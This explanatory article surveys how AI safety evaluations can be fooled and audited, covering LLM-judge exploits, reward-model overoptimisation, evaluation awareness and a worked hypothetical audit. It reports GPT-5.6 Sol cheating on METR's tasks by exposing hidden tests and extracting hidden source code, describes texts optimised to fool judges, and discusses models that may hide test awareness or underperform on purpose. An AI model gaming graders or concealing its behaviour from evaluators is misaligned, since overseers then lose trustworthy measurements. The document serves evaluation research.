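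Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, retrained an LLM judge to repair a flaw they found when a training run collapsed. The judge was rewarding a model for matching reference answers, and the model had learned to write little more than an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". On one dataset, Qwen2.5-72B accepted that phrase alone as a correct answer 67% of the time, GPT-4o 29% and Claude 4 0.5%.

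Zhao and colleagues took only the first sentence of each of 20,000 generated solutions, labelled it as a wrong answer and added it to the training data for two judges. The retrained judges accepted almost no empty answers on most tests, though the larger one still accepted up to about 5% on one dataset. The smaller judge's agreement with people remained high (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). The test phrases weren't in the training data, but they were the same kind of empty answer as the training examples, so the result doesn't show that the judges would resist a text like the one Zheng and colleagues designed.

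Other defences have had limited success. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) introduced an automated way of attacking judges. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), vulnerability was widespread in tests of 15 attacks and seven defences on 12 judges, and changing the judge's prompt template could shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points. A robustness test therefore applies to a judge together with its prompt, so a developer who edits the prompt needs to repeat the test.

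### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Time horizon is a measure of capability, but it is relevant to safety because METR uses it to help judge whether a model could automate AI research.

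GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that exposed hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

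| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding flaws in the test. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

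METR used other evidence, including benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities, to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so different wording could change the time horizon even if the model's ability stayed the same.

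### Constant, random and damaged answers

The easiest stress test is to score policies that can't have the target property. For a refusal benchmark, these could include always refusing, always complying and choosing at random. For a benchmark with an LLM judge, they could include giving blank answers, stock phrases or long irrelevant text. If a real model scores close to one of these policies, its score is little evidence that it has the property. On the R-Judge benchmark, for example, always answering "unsafe" got a higher F1 score than five models.

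These tests need no training and few or no human ratings, but passing them is weak evidence of robustness if the tester tried only obvious answers. Zheng and colleagues first tried persuasive texts that praised themselves, which won less than 1% of comparisons. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, even the specially structured text won only 2.9% after length control, but an automated search for a better opening raised this to 95.4%. Testers should include a search and report how long it ran. Zheng and colleagues' search against the AlpacaEval judge used ten instructions and 384 steps, and many benchmark developers could run a search of that size.

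A metric can also fail by missing real damage. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a protocol for testing any metric. The researchers run the same session with and without a deliberate flaw and check whether the flawed version scores lower. They count a suite of metrics as successful if any one of them detects the flaw, so a larger suite has more chances to succeed. The protocol covers only the flaws the tester thinks of, while training can introduce others.

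### Training a model on the score

A more demanding test is to train a model to raise the score, then check it on a measure not used in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show how to do this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated one large reward model as the ground truth and used its labels to train smaller reward models as proxies. When they optimised language models to score higher on a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the large reward model's score rose at first and later fell.

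One of their optimisation methods generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. For this method, the withheld score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, another measure of how far behaviour has moved from the starting model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed that it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

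A researcher testing a safety metric would save versions of the model throughout training and also score each one with trusted human ratings or a benchmark that uses a different scoring method. The point where these scores diverge from the metric shows how much optimisation the metric can withstand. Reading the answers from later versions shows which feature the model has exploited. Zhao and colleagues found a flaw this way by accident when a run collapsed.

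Most of the cost comes from training and ratings. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people because a study of this kind needs so many labels. That makes the experiment cheaper, but an exploit that fools both this model and the reward model being optimised looks like real progress. Two LLM judges might both favour apologies, for example, so the withheld measure should use a different method from the metric being tested.

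The result may also not transfer to another kind of optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved models much further in KL divergence than choosing the best of n answers did, both before and after the peak, so a safe distance for one method doesn't show what distance is safe for the other. Model size made little difference to the gap between proxy and withheld scores in their models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, but these models only wrote text in reply to prompts. A small test model probably wouldn't discover the exploits that GPT-5.6 Sol found in METR's software.

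### Hidden items and measures kept out of training

Hidden test items show whether a model has memorised the public ones. If a model scores 95% on public items and 80% on hidden items of equal difficulty, the 15-point difference suggests overfitting to the public set. But the benchmark's owner has to write and protect the extra items and run the test for everyone, and outsiders can't inspect the hidden items for mistakes.

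Testing on hidden items can't detect an exploit that works on all items, such as Zheng and colleagues' fixed answer. A model can also gain access to the hidden items, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, so the tests and scoring code should be on a separate system from the one where the model works. Repeated use also makes hidden scores less reliable. A developer who submits 100 versions and releases the one with the best hidden score has again selected for luck, even if nobody has seen the items. Limiting the number of submissions and testing the chosen version once on unused items reduce this problem.

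A developer can also exclude an entire measure from training, but this gives up a signal that could have improved the model. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI didn't train against GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning, because such training would push a model to conceal its intentions. METR regards the model's fairly open cheating as some reassurance that OpenAI would also detect more serious misbehaviour.

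A measure excluded from training can still come under pressure indirectly. If developers discard every version of a model that does badly on it and change the training until one does well, they are slowly optimising for it. A good result then becomes harder to interpret. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. It adds that a traditional evaluation before release can't settle whether they have, since the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

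## Auditing a claimed safety improvement from start to finish

An auditor checking a claimed safety improvement usually starts with two scores and doesn't know which correlated feature, if any, explains the difference. The audit below and all its figures are invented. A developer gives the old and new versions of an agent the same 1,000 harmful tasks. The old version completes 120 and the new one completes 40, so the developer announces that harmful behaviour has fallen by two thirds.

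### Refusals and failed attempts

The auditor first looks at the runs that didn't end in a completed task. Refusals rose only from 800 to 810, while failed attempts rose from 80 to 150, so failed attempts account for 70 of the 80 lost completions. The new version still attempted 190 tasks, compared with 200 before, but it completed 21% of them, down from 60%.

The model completed fewer harmful tasks, which matters in itself, but the gain may not last. If a later version attempts the same 190 tasks and succeeds 60% of the time again, completions will go back up to 114.

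Real agents can differ just as much in why they are harmless. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight phone-operating agents at 700 risky moments from real phone use, such as a screen that demands payment before a download. It recorded whether each agent's next action was safe, unsafe or ineffective. AutoGLM, the weakest agent at ordinary phone tasks, avoided the unsafe action in 90.5% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 89.6%. But Gemini took the safe action in 62.0% of cases and AutoGLM in 19.0%.

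Tang and colleagues also removed the screenshots from 200 of the cases. The average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, because agents that couldn't see the screen mostly did nothing useful. A metric that counted only harm would have shown a large safety improvement. The "no use" category probably includes some sensible actions that the answer key left out. But when Tang and colleagues gave credit for one common type, no agent's safe rate rose by more than 4.8 points.

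The auditor therefore needs to know why the 150 attempts failed. As with AgentHarm, harmless versions of the tasks can help show this. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, pairs each risky task with a harmless twin and drops the pair if the agent fails the twin. The agent may also fail the twin because it refuses harmless requests, so the auditor has to read some of those runs. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) points out that a task can fail through no fault of the agent, because of missing context, the test environment, the software that runs the agent or the program that checks the result. If the developer changed any of these between the two tests, the auditor should rerun the old version under the new conditions.

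If the new version does as well as the old one on the matched harmless tasks, a general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation. The agent may instead be stopping partway through harmful tasks, or doing them badly on purpose.

### Splitting the runs by voiced suspicion

The auditor next checks whether the new version behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, by comparing the runs in which the agent wrote that it might be in a test with the rest.

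| Version | Attempts without voiced suspicion | Attempts with voiced suspicion | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 190 of 900 (21%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 20% |
| New | 150 of 600 (25%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 19% |

The overall attempt rate fell by one point, although it rose among unsuspecting runs and stayed the same among suspecting ones. The overall rate fell because the new version voiced suspicion four times as often, and both versions attempted fewer tasks in suspecting runs.

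To remove the effect of this change in the mix, the auditor applies the new version's rates to the old version's mix of runs:

0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 10% = 23.5%.

With the mix held fixed, the attempt rate rises from 20% to 23.5% instead of falling to 19%. Demographers call this method standardisation and use it to compare death rates in populations with different age distributions.

The result depends on which mix the auditor chooses. With the new version's mix, the old version's rate would be 16.7%, so the rise to 19% is only 2.3 points. A method that the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 avoids having to choose. As Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) explain in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, it divides the difference between two overall rates into two sums over the groups:

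- each group's change in share, multiplied by its average rate
- each group's change in rate, multiplied by its average share.

Here the first sum is −3.9 points and the second is +2.9, which add up to the observed change of −1. The calculation uses only the counts in the table, so an outsider could do it if the developer published those counts.

Chance could explain some of these changes. If the runs are independent, the rise from 21% to 25% has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to +8.3 points, and the overall fall of one point has a margin of error of 3.5 points. The drop in completions from 12% to 4% is too large for chance to explain.

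### Why the split is only descriptive

Even with many more runs, splitting them by whether the model suspected a test couldn't show that the new version behaves worse when it doesn't suspect one. Suspicion depends on both the task and the version rather than being randomly assigned, so training may have changed which tasks end up in each group.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they group patients by something that happened after treatment began. Hirji and Fagerland (2009), in *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, call such groups "improper" subgroups. One of their examples is a heart disease trial that compares the severity of chest pain among survivors only. If the drug keeps weaker patients alive, the survivors who took it may look sicker than those in the control group, even though the drug works.

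The audit's figures could have arisen in a similar way:

| Tasks | Old version's attempts | New version's attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 600 on which neither version voiced suspicion | 150 | 150 |
| 300 on which only the new version did | 40 | 30 |
| 100 on which both did | 10 | 10 |

These counts match the earlier table, but the new version is no worse in any row. It became suspicious of 300 tasks that the old version had mostly refused, which left the more tempting tasks in the unsuspecting group. If the old version's 190 attempts had instead been spread evenly over its 900 unsuspecting runs, about 127 of them would have been on the 600 tasks in the first row, and the new version's 150 would be an increase.

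Both versions ran the same tasks, so the auditor can check which of these happened. But this doesn't establish the effect of suspicion, because an agent may voice suspicion on one run of a task and not on the next, and whatever makes it suspicious may also make it refuse.

A model's remarks about being tested are also an unreliable sign of whether it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than Opus 4.5 (45.5% against 12.5%), but it mentioned being tested less often without being asked (2.3% against 11.0%). An auditor who counted only these unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

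### The experiment that would settle it

The auditor has to control the agent's suspicion that it is being tested instead of observing it. To do this, the auditor randomly assigns runs of both versions either to steering that suppresses awareness of being tested or to steering with control vectors, then asks the agent whether it suspected a test. If the suppression worked and the new version attempts more tasks than the old one under suppression, the training has made the agent worse when it doesn't suspect a test. If the new version attempts fewer, the improvement doesn't depend on suspicion.

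Detecting a difference between 21% and 25% with 80% probability would take about 1,800 independent runs of each version under suppression. The control vectors are essential because steering can affect refusal directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suppressed the neurons linked to voiced suspicion in QwQ-32B. The loss of the written suspicion itself explained only 4–10% of the resulting drop in refusals.

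Announcing the test in randomly chosen prompts is no substitute, because it can add suspicion but can't remove any that the agent already has.

### How far the auditor's own choices move the rate

The attempt rate also depends on how the auditor measures it, including which judge decides what counts as an attempt. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, describe a measurement pipeline from Microsoft that records such choices in a written specification, so that researchers can change one and rerun the audit. It works as follows:

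1. Researchers describe a behaviour and the setting in plain language. A language model drafts a list of specific problematic and acceptable patterns, and the researchers edit it.
2. The pipeline turns the list into a rubric that says what evidence the judge needs for each criterion.
3. The researchers combine the behaviours with different conditions, such as a user who states a false premise, and a language model writes scenarios for each combination.
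4. Another language model plays the user in conversations with the system under test.
5. An LLM judge decides which criteria apply to each conversation and whether the system met them. A single violation makes the whole conversation non-compliant.
6. The pipeline reports the share of conversations that comply, so a higher rate is better.

Fogliato and colleagues used it to test GPT-5.5 for deception in 120 conversations. With Grok 4.3 as the user and GPT-5.5 as the judge, the deception rate was 82%. Repeating the conversations with the same settings gave rates of 82% to 87%. Using GPT-5.5 as the user raised the rate above 90%, and so did telling the judge to flag only unambiguous evidence. When different judges scored the original conversations, the rate ranged from 80% to 95%.

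Two judges can flag similar numbers of conversations but disagree about which ones to flag. The GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 judges' rates were only two percentage points apart, but they disagreed on 26 of the 120 conversations. At least one of them flagged 36 conversations, and both flagged only 10.

The judge also changed which system looked best:

| Judge | Rate for GPT-5.5 | Rate for Opus 4.7 | Rate for Grok 4.3 |
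|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 18 points with one judge and trails it by 17 with another. A judge that was ten points stricter with every system would not change the gap between two systems, so the auditor should check how much the gap changes from judge to judge, as well as how much the rates change. Fogliato and colleagues advise against basing a release decision on a gap smaller than the shift that reasonable alternative choices produce. Their study does not establish which judge is right.

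The number of criteria matters too, because one violation is enough to fail a conversation. If the judge wrongly reports a violation with probability α on each of k independent criteria, a system that never violates any of them will fail with probability

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.

With ten criteria and a 2% false alarm rate on each, the judge would wrongly flag at least one criterion in 18% of conversations, so a perfect system would score 82%. The match with GPT-5.5's baseline rate is a coincidence, because not every criterion applies to every conversation and a judge's errors may not be independent. But the formula shows that a more detailed rubric can lower the rate even if the system doesn't change.

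Fogliato and colleagues then tested three other concepts, varying the judge, how they elicited the behaviour and the scoring rule. Depending on the rule, a conversation failed if it violated any applicable criterion or only if it violated most of them.

- For *crisis response*, the way of eliciting the behaviour mattered most. The rate for the worst-case method differed by more than 30 points from the rate for a natural mixture of methods, compared with a difference of 8 points between scoring rules.
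- *Disability representation* showed the same pattern more mildly.
- For *inference of sensitive attributes*, none of these changes moved the rate by more than about 6 points. But the rates for individual criteria ranged from 0% to 50%, so the stable total concealed very different behaviours.

The 30-point difference for crisis response comes from measuring two different things, worst-case behaviour and typical behaviour, and isn't measurement error. An auditor has to decide which of them the claim is about before comparing two versions.

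In the hypothetical audit, a second judge should relabel the runs from both versions, because the ten extra refusals could easily disappear if that judge counts a late refusal as an attempt. Completions are less open to dispute if a program can check whether the agent did the task. The developer can fairly claim that the new version completed fewer harmful tasks in this test, but has no good evidence that the agent refuses more often.

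### What an evaluation report should contain

Several groups have proposed reporting standards that would make such an audit easier. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) recommends that developers describe how they graded the answers and which safeguards were active during testing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends stating which decisions the results will inform, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting 95% intervals and testing how sensitive the judge is to its prompt. The checklist by Yu and colleagues includes an explanation from developers of how the score relates to the real safety concern.

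A missing item doesn't prove that an improvement is false, but it limits what a reader can conclude.

| What the report should give | What to conclude if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Separate counts of refusals, failed attempts and completions | Fewer completions may mean only that the agent failed more often |
| Results on harmless versions of the tasks | Harmful completions may return when the agent becomes more capable |
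| Scores of constant baselines | A good score may require no ability to tell safe from unsafe |
| How often each version suspected a test, and an experiment that varied suspicion | The improvement may not extend to ordinary use |
| The judge, its instructions, the scoring rule and a second judge's results | The ranking may reflect one judge's standard |
| Results under several framings, with reruns and 95% intervals | Small differences may be due to wording or chance |
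| Safeguards active in each test | A filter may have caused the change, not the model |
| Whether the developer trained on the measure or used it to choose a version | The score probably overstates the improvement |

Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as test questions about biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers give these details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. Readers can then tell whether anyone independent has seen the details missing from the report.
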